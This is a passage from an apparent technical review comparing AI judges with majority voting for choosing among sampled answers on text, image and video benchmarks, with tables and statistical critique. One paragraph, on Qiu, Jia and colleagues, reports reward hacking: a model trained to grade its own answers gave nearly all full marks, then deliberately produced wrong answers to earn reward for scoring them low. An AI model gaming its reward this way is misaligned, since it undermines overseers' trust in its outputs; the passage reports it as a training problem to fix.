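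*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) compares scoring by the model itself with agreement among different models. For each problem, Liu took 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B and selected one by each of three methods. The first was a majority vote. The second chose the candidate that a single model scored highest. For the third, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined the choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

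| Test | Vote | Self-scoring | Agreement among models | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

Self-scoring did worse than the vote on five of the seven tests, tied on one, and beat it by 0.1 points on the other. Agreement among models beat the vote on all seven. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it recovered the whole difference between the vote and oracle selection, but the test has only 30 problems and the gain was six problems. On OlympiadBench, with 674 problems, it recovered about half of the difference. On GPQA it recovered 13%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

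The comparison gives the third method an advantage because it adds three more models that can solve the problems. On AIME 2024, the panel's most common answer was right for 70.0% of the problems, but the 12 candidates included a right answer for only 56.7%. Returning the panel's answer would have been better than using it to choose a candidate. Liu also notes that when the panel's members differ greatly in strength, the vote does not beat its strongest member. As with two candidates, a fair test should include the best single model.

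### Letting the judge overrule a vote only with evidence

A program can also limit when it accepts a judge's choice. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, proposed a rule for questions that come with documents, and in August 2026 reported a test of it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The rule uses three possible answers: the majority answer among the candidates, the judge's choice, and a "repair", which is a new answer that a verifier derives and checks separately. An answer counts as certified if its exact wording appears in the documents. The program then works through four steps:

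1. If the majority answer is certified, return it, whatever the judge prefers.
2. If it is not, but the judge's choice is, return the judge's choice.
3. If neither is certified but the repair is, return the repair.
4. If none of the three is certified, return the majority answer.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. The majority answer is "Dubai" and the judge prefers "Doha". If the documents mention Doha but not Dubai, the program returns "Doha". If they mention both cities, the program certifies the majority answer and returns "Dubai", although the judge was right. The certificate shows only that the answer's words occur somewhere in the documents, not that they answer the question. A correct answer also fails certification if the documents word it differently.

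The rule protects a correct majority answer well, because the judge can replace it only if it is missing from the documents and the judge's wrong answer appears in them.

Zhang and colleagues developed the rule on 120 questions, then tested it once, without further changes, on 30 others. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four candidates for each question, and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged them. They also ran larger tests on HotpotQA and GSM8K, with candidates from four versions of the Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

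| How the program selects | HotpotQA, 30 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | GSM8K, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.3 | 15.3 | 55.4 |
| Majority vote | 20.0 | 15.3 | 55.8 |
| Judge without restrictions | 10.0 | 15.7 | 56.8 |
| Restricted rule | 26.7 | 17.3 | 58.2 |

On the 30 questions, these percentages are four, six, three and eight correct answers. The rule beat the vote by two questions. If a change were equally likely to help or hurt, two changes would go in the same direction half the time, so this result is almost no evidence about which method is better. The unrestricted judge got three fewer questions right than the vote here, but one more in the larger test.

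The judge's contribution to the 30 decisions is also unclear. The program kept the majority answer 22 times, replaced it with the judge's choice four times and replaced it with a repair four times. Two of these eight replacements corrected a wrong answer, and the other six replaced one wrong answer with another. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the two corrections came from the judge or from the repairs, so the judge's choices may not have corrected any answers.

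The 300-question test is better evidence for the rule as a whole. The rule gained six correct answers over the vote and lost none, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. On GSM8K, the program used a different rule that did not use the judge's preference. It returned the verifier's calculated answer if that passed a check, and the majority answer otherwise. The gain there supports having the verifier solve the problem again, much as in the studies by Stephan and Liu.

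A photograph has no text to search unless the answer is printed in it, so a visual system would need another independent check before letting a judge overrule a vote.

### Why more judges may add little

Three judges can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested this with 16 small models that graded answers as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the reference answer and did not have to choose between candidates. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 answers. The study then took majority votes from all ten panels of three that could be formed from the five best judges. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the best one improved on Phi-4 by 0.06 points, or about 39 answers.

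If the three judges in that best panel had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues explain the shortfall with a formula. Let ε be the probability that one judge is wrong, K the number of judges, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The share of judges who are wrong varies from answer to answer, with variance

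ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and three judges have a third of the variance of one, because the other two usually outvote a judge that makes a mistake. If ρ is 1, the judges are always right or wrong together, so voting doesn't reduce the variance. As the number of judges K grows, the variance approaches ρ times that of a single judge, so adding more judges with the same correlation soon stops helping.

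Laddha and colleagues infer the high correlation from the panels' results, but some of it may come from labelling errors. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%, even though they were shown the correct option. The scores could be this similar because the program that labelled the answers misread some of them, which would make all the judges appear to make the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program can mislabel answers but expect this to be rare.

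Having the judges debate their verdicts lowered their scores. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after debating, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, although its strongest member was also Qwen3-4B. When the judges initially disagreed, a correct judge switched to the wrong verdict after debating in 35% to 40% of cases.

Liu's panel did better partly because its members' errors overlapped less. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Liu compared panels of the same size and average accuracy to separate this effect from the strength of the added models. On AIME 2024, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate than repeated samples from one model.

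The number of possible answers also affects how often models make the same mistake. Two solvers that both get a competition problem wrong will often give different numbers, so their errors do not form a majority, whereas two judges that both choose wrongly between answers A and B must choose the same one. Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases. All four of Liu's models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On GPQA, this sometimes happened because every model applied the same textbook convention where the question required something else.

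Agreement is still a useful sign of reliability. All four models gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

### A biomedical system that replaced its vote

Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) at the University of Aveiro entered the 2026 BioASQ challenge, an annual competition in answering biomedical questions from published research. In their paper, *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, they replaced majority voting with a judge because they wanted a method that could check answers against the documents, which a vote cannot do.

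The old system used a separate rule for each type of question. For yes/no questions, it took the more common answer, with ties counting as "yes". For questions answered with a name, it merged the models' ranked lists, and for questions answered with a list, it kept the items that enough models had given. In the new system, the judge reads the question, the documents and all the candidate answers, and scores each candidate for correctness, support in the documents and completeness. It then picks one or combines several into a new answer.

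Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare voting and the judge on the same candidates. In the part of the competition where systems had to find their own documents, they used voting in the first round and the judge in the second, and the questions and models also differed between rounds. The table shows how far their best score in each round was above the median entry. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Question type | Voting, first round | Judge, second round |
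|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.000 | +0.010 |
| Name | +0.050 | +0.008 |
| List | 0.000 | +0.068 |

The round with a judge had better results on list questions and worse results on name questions, but the change of models could explain either difference. Within the second round, the two entries with a judge scored 0.31 and 0.32 on list questions, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for three entries in which models debated an answer. These scores don't show that a judge does better than a vote. One of the judge entries also used the three best candidates instead of one, which may have helped because a combined list can include items that no single candidate has.

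The team also used the judge in the first round, but in a part of the competition where the organisers supplied the relevant documents, so those scores cannot be compared with the voting scores either. The team switched to debates for the last two rounds. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their own advance testing of answers unreliable because the available measures did not match human ratings well. But for yes/no questions, names and lists, they could have compared the judge with the old voting rules by applying both to the same set of saved candidates from an earlier year, for which they already had the correct answers.

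## Judge or majority vote on questions about still images

Several studies of questions about still images have compared a judge with a majority vote on the same candidate answers, which the Aveiro team did not do. An untrained judge usually does worse than the vote, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. A judge trained for the task can do better than the vote, but typically by only one to five points, and this advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows.

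### Six small models judging their own answers

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with two to seven billion parameters. Five of them had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to improve their reasoning. Each model wrote four answers to each of 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA collection, then saw all four together and chose one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

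| Model | One answer | Own choice, with image | Own choice, without image | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

On average, the vote raised accuracy from 38.8% to 41.8%, while self-selection with the image lowered it to 36.9%. Without VLAA-Thinker-3B, self-selection gained about one point over a single answer and the vote gained about three. Self-selection beat the vote only for Qwen2-VL-2B and R1-VL-7B, by two or three questions each. With eight samples, the vote was more accurate than self-selection for all five models tested, including R1-VL-7B.

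VLAA-Thinker-3B's fall from 44.2% to 27.5% is probably not due to poor judgement alone, because picking one of its own samples at random should score about as well as a single answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tended to solve the question again instead of choosing a candidate. If those replies named no candidate and the program marked them wrong, much of the loss came from replies in the wrong format, and using the majority vote's answer in those cases would have prevented it.

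The prompt may also have hurt the models' performance, because it required a reply of the form "I choose response [number] because", which puts the choice before the reasons. In Soumik's tests on text, judges did better when they reasoned first.

### Whether the image helped

According to the paper's abstract, voting and self-selection both improve accuracy. The table supports this only for voting. Three of the six models were less accurate with self-selection than with a single answer, although one of them, VL-Rethinker-7B, lost only 0.2 points.

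Wu and colleagues also report that the models judge better without the image. On GeoQA with four samples, only the two VLAA-Thinker models did better without it, and the other four did slightly worse. The average rose without the image, from 36.9% to 37.6%, but only because VLAA-Thinker-3B gained 4.1 points. With eight samples, three of the five models did better without the image, one did worse and one scored the same.

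The five models trained with reinforcement learning also answered 1,000 questions from MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about charts, diagrams and photographs. The vote beat self-selection with the image in all ten comparisons, five with four samples and five with eight. Its lead averaged 8.4 points and ranged from 0.4 for VL-Rethinker-7B with four samples to 17.2 for VLAA-Thinker-3B with eight. These models have no single-answer score, so it is unclear whether self-selection improved on a single answer.

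On MathVista, removing the image improved scores in five comparisons and lowered them in the other five. With four samples, R1-VL-7B gained 4.5 points without the image, but VLAA-Thinker-7B lost 7.3. On average, scores were only 0.7 points higher with the image. One possible reason is that each candidate's reasoning already includes what the model read from the image, so showing the same model the image again adds little.

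### An untrained judge that beat the vote

An untrained judge can beat a majority vote. In *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write five answers to each question in ten visual tasks and judge each answer five times as correct or incorrect. They then chose the answer with the most "correct" verdicts. With reasoning written only in text, this method beat the vote on seven tasks, tied on one and lost on two. Average accuracy across the ten tasks was 56.7% with one answer, 59.3% with the vote and 61.4% with the judge.

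GPT-4o-mini judged each answer separately and repeatedly, whereas Wu's models chose once among all of them. Either the method or the stronger model could explain the better result. Judging also took 25 verdicts on top of the five answers, so a vote over 30 answers would have been a fairer comparison than a vote over five.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its own answers and retry the ones it rejected. Accuracy on one set of general visual questions ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% depending only on the checking prompt, and the best prompt differed from test to test. The model was judging one answer at a time, but a judge choosing among several may be just as sensitive to wording. A poor result with one prompt, such as Wu's, therefore doesn't prove that the model can't judge.

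### Training a judge to reason before choosing

Pi and colleagues trained MR. Judge to compare the candidates in writing before naming one. To build sets of answers in which the best one was known, they took existing image questions and answers, treated each existing answer as the best, and had a vision-language model write flawed versions of it. A flawed version might mention an object that isn't in the image, contain a wrong calculation or leave out important information. The original answer only had to be better than the flawed versions. Each training question offered two to four candidates in random order.

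The judge also needed examples of good reasoning, which vision-language models could not reliably write. Pi and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model describe each image, then gave the description and a hint about the right choice to a text-only reasoning model. Another model removed mentions of the hint and changed phrases such as "the image description" to "the image". They used the resulting explanations to train Qwen2.5-VL to reason about candidates.

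In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a reply received a reward of 0.9 for the right choice and 0.1 for the right format, but nothing if it exceeded a length limit. Without the limit, replies grew longer during training, and some repeated themselves or never ended. The finished seven-billion-parameter judge scored 75.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 47.5% for its base model.

The first section gave this judge's result on MM-Vet with Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model. The table adds results for three other answering models, again with four answers per question and scores out of 100.

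| Answering model | One answer | MR. Judge's choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2B | 52.3 | 60.0 | 7.7 |
| InternVL-8B | 53.9 | 58.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.6 | 59.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 67.8 | 3.8 |

Within each family, the smaller model gained more. Two LLaVA-OneVision models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, gained 3.9 and 3.8 points. Their scores are nearly identical on every part of the test. This is surprising for models so different in size, and one model's reported scores may be a mistake.

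The large gains for small models are less useful than they look. MR. Judge is built on Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 64.0 with a single answer, and none of the weaker models reached that score even with the judge's help. Anyone able to run the judge could probably get better answers by asking Qwen2.5-7B directly. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) notes that reported gains from verifiers often mix the benefit of selection with the verifier's own skill at the task. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that selection helps, because the judge is built on the same model that gives the answers.

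Pi and colleagues did not test a majority vote, so none of these gains shows that the judge is better than one. Votes are hard to count on MM-Vet because many answers are free-form, but it would have been feasible to count them for some of the mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B made its largest gain in mathematics, from 58.1 to 73.1, and a vote might have produced some of it. A rule that always picks the longest answer would also have been a useful comparison, because the judge's criteria reward detail.

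On LLaVA-Bench, another test with free-form answers, MR. Judge compared the candidates in pairs until one was left, as in the knockout tournament described in the first section. Scores rose with the number of candidates, but again there was no majority vote to compare with.

### A trained verifier on mathematics

*MM-Verify* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained judge with a vote. The judge, MM-Verifier, is Qwen2-VL-7B trained to check solutions to visual mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step checks of sample solutions, and the researchers kept only the checks whose verdict agreed with the known answer. After training MM-Verifier on these, they had it write more checks, filtered them the same way, and used them for a second round of training.

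The table shows accuracy in per cent with 12 samples per question. MathVerse is a second test of mathematics with diagrams, and MM-Reasoner is a model that Sun and colleagues trained to write long solutions.

| Test | Answering model | Vote | Untrained 7B judge | Untrained 72B judge | MM-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 64.1 |
| MathVista | Llama-3.2-11B | 51.3 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 55.9 |
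| MathVista | MM-Reasoner | 64.8 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 65.2 |
| MathVerse | Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.8 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| MathVerse | Llama-3.2-11B | 24.0 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 24.7 |
| MathVerse | MM-Reasoner | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.3 |

The untrained judges marked each candidate as correct or incorrect, and the program took a vote among those marked correct. A judge that marked every candidate as correct would have left the vote unchanged. These judges lowered accuracy by as much as 9.4 points, so they must often have rejected correct answers while accepting incorrect ones. A judge with ten times as many parameters was only slightly better.

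These results also show how much the baseline matters. Qwen2-VL-7B scores 52.5% on MathVista with a single answer. The untrained 7B judge gained 1.9 points over that score, which looks like a modest success until it is compared with the 10.4 points that majority vote gained from the same samples.

MM-Verifier beat majority voting for every answering model on both MathVista and MathVerse, whether there were 4, 8 or 12 samples. But as the number of samples rose from 4 to 12, its average lead fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points on MathVista and from 3.7 to 1.0 on MathVerse, because majority voting gained more from the extra samples.

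Judging also takes more compute than voting over the same number of answers. If each check is one call, generating and checking four answers takes eight calls, the same as a vote over eight answers. With the number of calls equal, MM-Verifier beat the vote in three of the six comparisons and lost in three, with an average lead of only 0.2 points. Its calls may also use more compute, since it reasons at length about each candidate.

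MM-Reasoner and MM-Verifier together reached 65.3% on MathVista, above GPT-4o's 63.8%. A majority vote over 12 of MM-Reasoner's answers, without a judge, reached 64.8%, also above GPT-4o.

Training a model to judge its own answers has given mixed results. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to answer questions and to score its answers. They also used the trained model to judge four answers from the original Qwen2-VL-7B. The results below are in per cent, and MMMU is a set of university-level questions with images.

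| Test | One answer | Vote | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 57.9 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| MMMU | 47.1 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.9 |

Training improved the judge on both tests, but it beat the vote only on MMMU. Training a good judge is difficult. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model for correctly marking answers as right or wrong, it soon gave nearly every answer full marks, because most of its answers were right. When they combined this reward with the reward for answering, the model began to produce obviously wrong answers and give them low scores, because an accurate low score still earned a reward. They solved these problems by rewarding the model for scoring right answers above wrong ones to the same question, which is also what selection requires, and by training answering and scoring separately.

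### Three judges for each step

A judge can also choose between reasoning steps before an answer is complete. In *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes three versions of each step. Three untrained judges, all running on the same model, then score each version from 0 to 1. The visual judge checks whether the image supports the step, the logical judge checks whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge checks whether it keeps to the question. The program adds the best version to the solution and moves to the next step.

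To combine the scores, VERDICT moves each one towards the other two. If r is a judge's raw score and m is the average of the other two judges' adjusted scores, its own adjusted score is

s = (m + λr)/(1 + λ).

A higher λ keeps a judge's adjusted score closer to its raw score. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The program solves the three equations together and accepts a step if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and lie, on average, less than 0.1 from that mean. Among accepted versions, it picks the one with the highest mean.

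For example, raw scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean is 0.71, but they differ from it by 0.11 on average, so the program rejects the step. Three raw scores of 0.7 stay the same, and the step passes. If no version passes, the program picks the one with the best balance of high mean and low disagreement.

Sinha and colleagues state that the adjustment never changes the mean, but in this example the mean rises from 0.70 to 0.71. Solving the equations shows that the adjusted mean is a weighted average of the raw scores, with weights of about 40% for the visual judge, 32% for the logical one and 28% for the contextual one. Some of VERDICT's advantage over plain averaging may therefore come from giving more weight to the visual judge, which could be done without adjusting for disagreement.

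The table shows average accuracy on six tests, which cover spatial relations, visual perception and science diagrams.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 66.31 |
| Vote over complete answers | 64.61 |
| Model chooses among its complete answers | 61.19 |
| Plain average of the three judges' scores for each step | 68.70 |
| VERDICT | 70.15 |

The judges are the same model that answers the questions, so the gain cannot come from a stronger judge. Plain averaging accounts for 2.4 of the 3.8 points gained over a single answer. The same model lost 5.1 points when it chose among complete answers, so judging each step seems to work much better. However, it takes nine scoring calls per step, and if the calls run one after another, the process takes 3.8 times as long as ordinary answering.

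VERDICT's lead over the majority vote is harder to interpret because the vote did unusually badly. It scored below a single answer on three of the six tests, including by 6.9 points on science diagrams, whereas voting raised accuracy in most other studies in this section. On the three tests where the vote helped, VERDICT led it by 1.9 to 4.2 points. Sinha and colleagues also varied λ on three tests, and the values they chose gave the best results on all three, so these settings may work less well on new questions.

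Each of five trained critics scored lower on average than both VERDICT and a single answer. LLaVA-Critic, the best of them, gained 5.2 points on a test of depth and distance but lost 6.8 on a companion test of counting and positions in flat images. MM-Verifier was not among the five. Its gains over the majority vote are all on mathematics, and a judge trained in one field may not help in another. With smaller judges of two billion parameters, VERDICT scored 0.4 points below a single answer on a test of three-dimensional reasoning.

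### Weighting the votes

Choosing the highest-scoring answer throws away the information that several samples agree. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, kept it by using scores to weight the votes. Their scores do not come from a judge. They multiply two measurements taken while the model writes an answer: the share of its attention that goes to the image, and how strongly its probabilities favour particular next words. The program ranks the N samples by score, and the sample with rank r contributes

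w = (N − r)/(N − 1)

votes to its answer. The top sample therefore counts as one vote and the bottom one as none.

In the first section's example, a plain vote returned "seed" by five samples to three, although the right answer was "leaf". If the "leaf" samples rank first, second and fourth, they contribute 1 + 6/7 + 4/7, or about 2.4 votes. The five "seed" samples contribute about 1.6, so the weighted vote returns "leaf".

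Across three small models and three tests, a single sampled answer was right 50.8% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring sample raised this to 53.8%, a plain majority vote to 55.4%, and a vote weighted by score to 56.4%. A program could also weight votes by a judge's scores, and a weak judge would then reduce accuracy less than if it chose the answer alone.

With Gemma4-E2B, a small Google model and the newest of the three, the plain vote lost its advantage over picking the highest-scoring sample. The model scored 47.3% with one answer. With 32 samples, it scored 50.4% with the plain vote, 50.6% with the highest-scoring sample and 51.7% with the weighted vote, which combines the two methods and still worked best.

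Most of the models in these comparisons are far behind current ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-VL-32B a score of 85.9% on MathVista with a single answer, higher than any combination of model and selection method above. At that accuracy, a judge that is right on 60% of discordant pairs could add at most 2.4 points, according to the first section's formula for two samples from one model. This is about half of what the judge could add for Qwen2-VL-7B.

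## Judge or majority vote on questions about video

A judge that beats a majority vote may be good at choosing among candidate answers, or it may be better at answering the question than the model that wrote the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?*, from November 2026, separates these explanations for questions about video by also having each judge answer without seeing the candidates. On its main test, the majority vote was right 58.9% of the time and the best judge 62.0%. On three other tests, the two strongest judges ranged from nine points above the vote to three points below it.

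### Choosing compared with solving

The main test, Video-Holmes, has 1,837 multiple-choice questions that require complex reasoning about a video. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times from 64 frames of the video, reasoning before it gave a letter. A second model, the judge, then viewed frames from the same video, read all eight answers and picked one. A single answer from Qwen3.5-27B was right 55.6% of the time. At least one of the eight answers was right for 78.8% of the questions, so a perfect judge could have beaten a majority vote by 19.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the judge, beat the majority vote by 3.1 points.

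The researchers report two measures for each judge:

- The margin over the vote is the judge's accuracy when choosing minus the vote's accuracy.
- The selection increment is the judge's accuracy when choosing minus the same judge's accuracy with the candidates withheld.

A simple equation connects them:

margin over the vote = selection increment + (judge's accuracy alone − vote's accuracy).

Suppose a majority vote is right 60% of the time and a judge's choices are right 70% of the time, a margin of 10 points. If the judge also scores 70% when it answers without seeing the candidates, they added nothing, and the program could have asked the judge directly. If it scores 50% without them, the candidates added 20 points, and neither model could have done as well by itself. The margin is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the judge is choosing among the candidates or solving the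 question itself.

### A large increment from a poor judge

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five judges choosing from the same Video-Holmes candidates. The figures may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Judge | Alone | Choosing | Selection increment | Margin over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5 | 51.8 | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7 | 57.3 | +17.6 | −1.6 |
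| InternVL3-38B | 47.7 | 58.6 | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The candidate answers improve a judge's accuracy less when the judge is more accurate on its own, because it can already answer most questions without them. Phi-3.5-V, a small Microsoft model, gained the most accuracy from the candidates but was still the furthest below the majority vote. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, gained the least and was more accurate than the vote.

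A judge can have a large increment without any skill at choosing. A program that picked one of the eight answers at random would be right 55.6% of the time, more often than Phi-3.5-V was. Phi-3.5-V's increment would have been 23.1 points instead of 19.3 if it had picked at random, and 26.4 points if it had copied the most common answer in its prompt.

Phi-3.5-V fell further behind the vote with 64 frames, the same number as Qwen3.5-27B, than with 24. The gap at 64 frames was 9.6 points, so the lower frame count does not explain its poor choices. It also finished 8.0 points below the vote on MLVU-Test, which has long videos.

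The researchers also had Qwen3.5-27B judge its own answers, and its accuracy was almost identical to the majority vote's. They report a gain of 28.7 points over the model answering alone, but this figure is inflated because a limit on reply length cut off much of the model's reasoning when it answered alone. It scored only 27.7% that way, half of what it scored when writing the candidates.

### Three more tests

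The table gives results for the two strongest judges on three more tests, again with candidates from Qwen3.5-27B. TempCompass tests whether models understand how a video changes over time, and VRBench requires several steps of reasoning about long narrative videos.

| Test | Judge | Vote (%) | Judge's choice (%) | Margin over the vote | Selection increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79 | 87.2 | +7.9 | −1.1 |
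| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 88.6 | +9.4 | +1.2 |
| MLVU-Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | 73 | 74.0 | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| MLVU-Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 70.9 | −2.0 | +11.2 |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91 | 87.8 | −3.3 | +3.7 |
| VRBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 | 89.3 | −1.6 | +4.0 |

The gains on TempCompass come almost entirely from the judge models' ability to answer the questions themselves, even though these gains look like the best evidence for judging. Muse Spark scored 88.3% when it answered without the candidates, so reading them made it slightly worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the candidates accounts for about one point of the 9.4-point gain.

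On VRBench, both judges did better with the candidates than without them, but still did worse than the majority vote. On MLVU-Test, the candidates raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 11 points, but the differences between the judges and the vote are small enough to be due to chance.

### Two conditions for beating the vote

The researchers conclude that a judge can beat the majority vote only if the judge is strong and the vote is not already close to its ceiling, which they place at roughly 87%. On Video-Holmes, where the vote was far below that level, only the two strongest judges beat it. Neither of them beat it on VRBench, where the vote reached 91%.

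When the majority vote is already highly accurate, a judge can correct few answers but could spoil many. On VRBench, the vote got 91 of every hundred questions right. In only about six of the rest was the right answer among the candidates. A judge could therefore correct at most about six answers per hundred questions, but it could replace any of the 91 right answers with a wrong one.

The evidence for a boundary at 87% is thin. It comes from VRBench and a second set of TempCompass candidates, which Muse Spark wrote. The vote over these candidates was right 87.5% of the time, and Muse Spark's margin as a judge fell from +7.9 points to −0.4. But Muse Spark was judging its own answers, so it probably shared the mistakes it was supposed to correct. On Video-Holmes, its margin also fell when it judged its own answers, from 2.8 points to 0.8, although the vote over them was right only 59.6% of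 the time. A test with a stronger judge from another family would show whether the vote's high accuracy or the shared mistakes mattered more.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that a judge will beat the majority vote. On MLVU-Test, the vote scored only 73%, yet neither strong judge clearly beat it. The researchers say they cannot explain why.

Judges mostly beat the vote where they were already more accurate than it without seeing the candidates. This was true of three of the four clear wins in the two tables, the exception being GPT-5.6 Sol's win on Video-Holmes. On MLVU-Test and VRBench, both judges were less accurate alone than the vote, and neither clearly beat it. The same comparison explains why a fairly small model, InternVL3-8B, beat the vote by 3.0 points on EgoSchema, a test with first-person videos. It scored 79.2% alone, compared with 76.6% for the vote, and seeing the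 candidates added only 0.4 points.

### Why the gap to the oracle did not predict success

The researchers found that the gain from judging did not increase with the gap between the vote and oracle selection. GPT-5.6 Sol's margin was −1.6 points on VRBench, where the gap was about 6 points, +9.4 on TempCompass (gap about 11), −2.0 on MLVU-Test (about 14) and +3.1 on Video-Holmes (about 20).

The gap includes every question where a right answer is available, whether or not the judge can recognise it. In multiple-choice tests, some of those answers are lucky guesses. Video-Holmes has options up to F, and a model guessing at random among six options would choose the right one at least once in eight tries on 77% of questions. Some of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers may therefore come with reasoning that gives a judge no basis for choosing them. Doubling the samples to 16 raised the oracle on Video-Holmes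 from 78.8% to 82.5%, while the vote rose only from 58.9% to 59.0%.

The researchers also tried to improve the candidates by letting the model that wrote them zoom in, crop images and retrieve more frames. On 500 EgoSchema questions, this did not change the oracle's accuracy.

### Counting only picks from the candidates

A judge that is supposed to choose a candidate answer can instead return a letter that is not among the candidates. Most studies count this as a successful selection if the letter is right. *Selecting or Solving?* uses a stricter rule and counts a pick only if it is both right and one of the candidates. This is a fair measure of choosing because each question has only one right letter. If that letter is not among the candidates, no choice among them could have succeeded.

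On TempCompass, strict scoring lowers Muse Spark's accuracy from 87.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 88.6% to 84.3%. Both are still four to five points above the vote. On Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol's margin falls from 3.1 points to 1.8. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which would normally count as significant, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for making three such comparisons on Video-Holmes. Muse Spark's margin under strict scoring was not significant after the correction either. The main test therefore does not establish that any judge beats the vote by choosing alone.

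Strict scoring removes only part of the credit a judge gets for solving the question itself. A judge can ignore the candidates and still get full credit whenever its own answer matches one of them. Only a comparison with the judge's accuracy when it answers without seeing the candidates can reveal this.

Forbidding judges from picking answers outside the candidates can lower accuracy. On TempCompass, about 5% of each judge's picks were outside the candidates, and more than 80% of these were right. On MLVU-Test, however, only about a quarter of Muse Spark's outside picks and about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's were right.

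### A weak judge that favours early options

Phi-3.5-V's choices on EgoSchema depended partly on where an option appeared in the list. Each of the 500 questions has five options, and the right answer was A for 20.2% of the questions and E for 23.4%. With 48 frames per video, Phi-3.5-V picked A 28.2% of the time and E 13.4%. With 16 frames, it picked A 24.6% of the time. None of the stronger judges picked A more than 1.4 percentage points too often.

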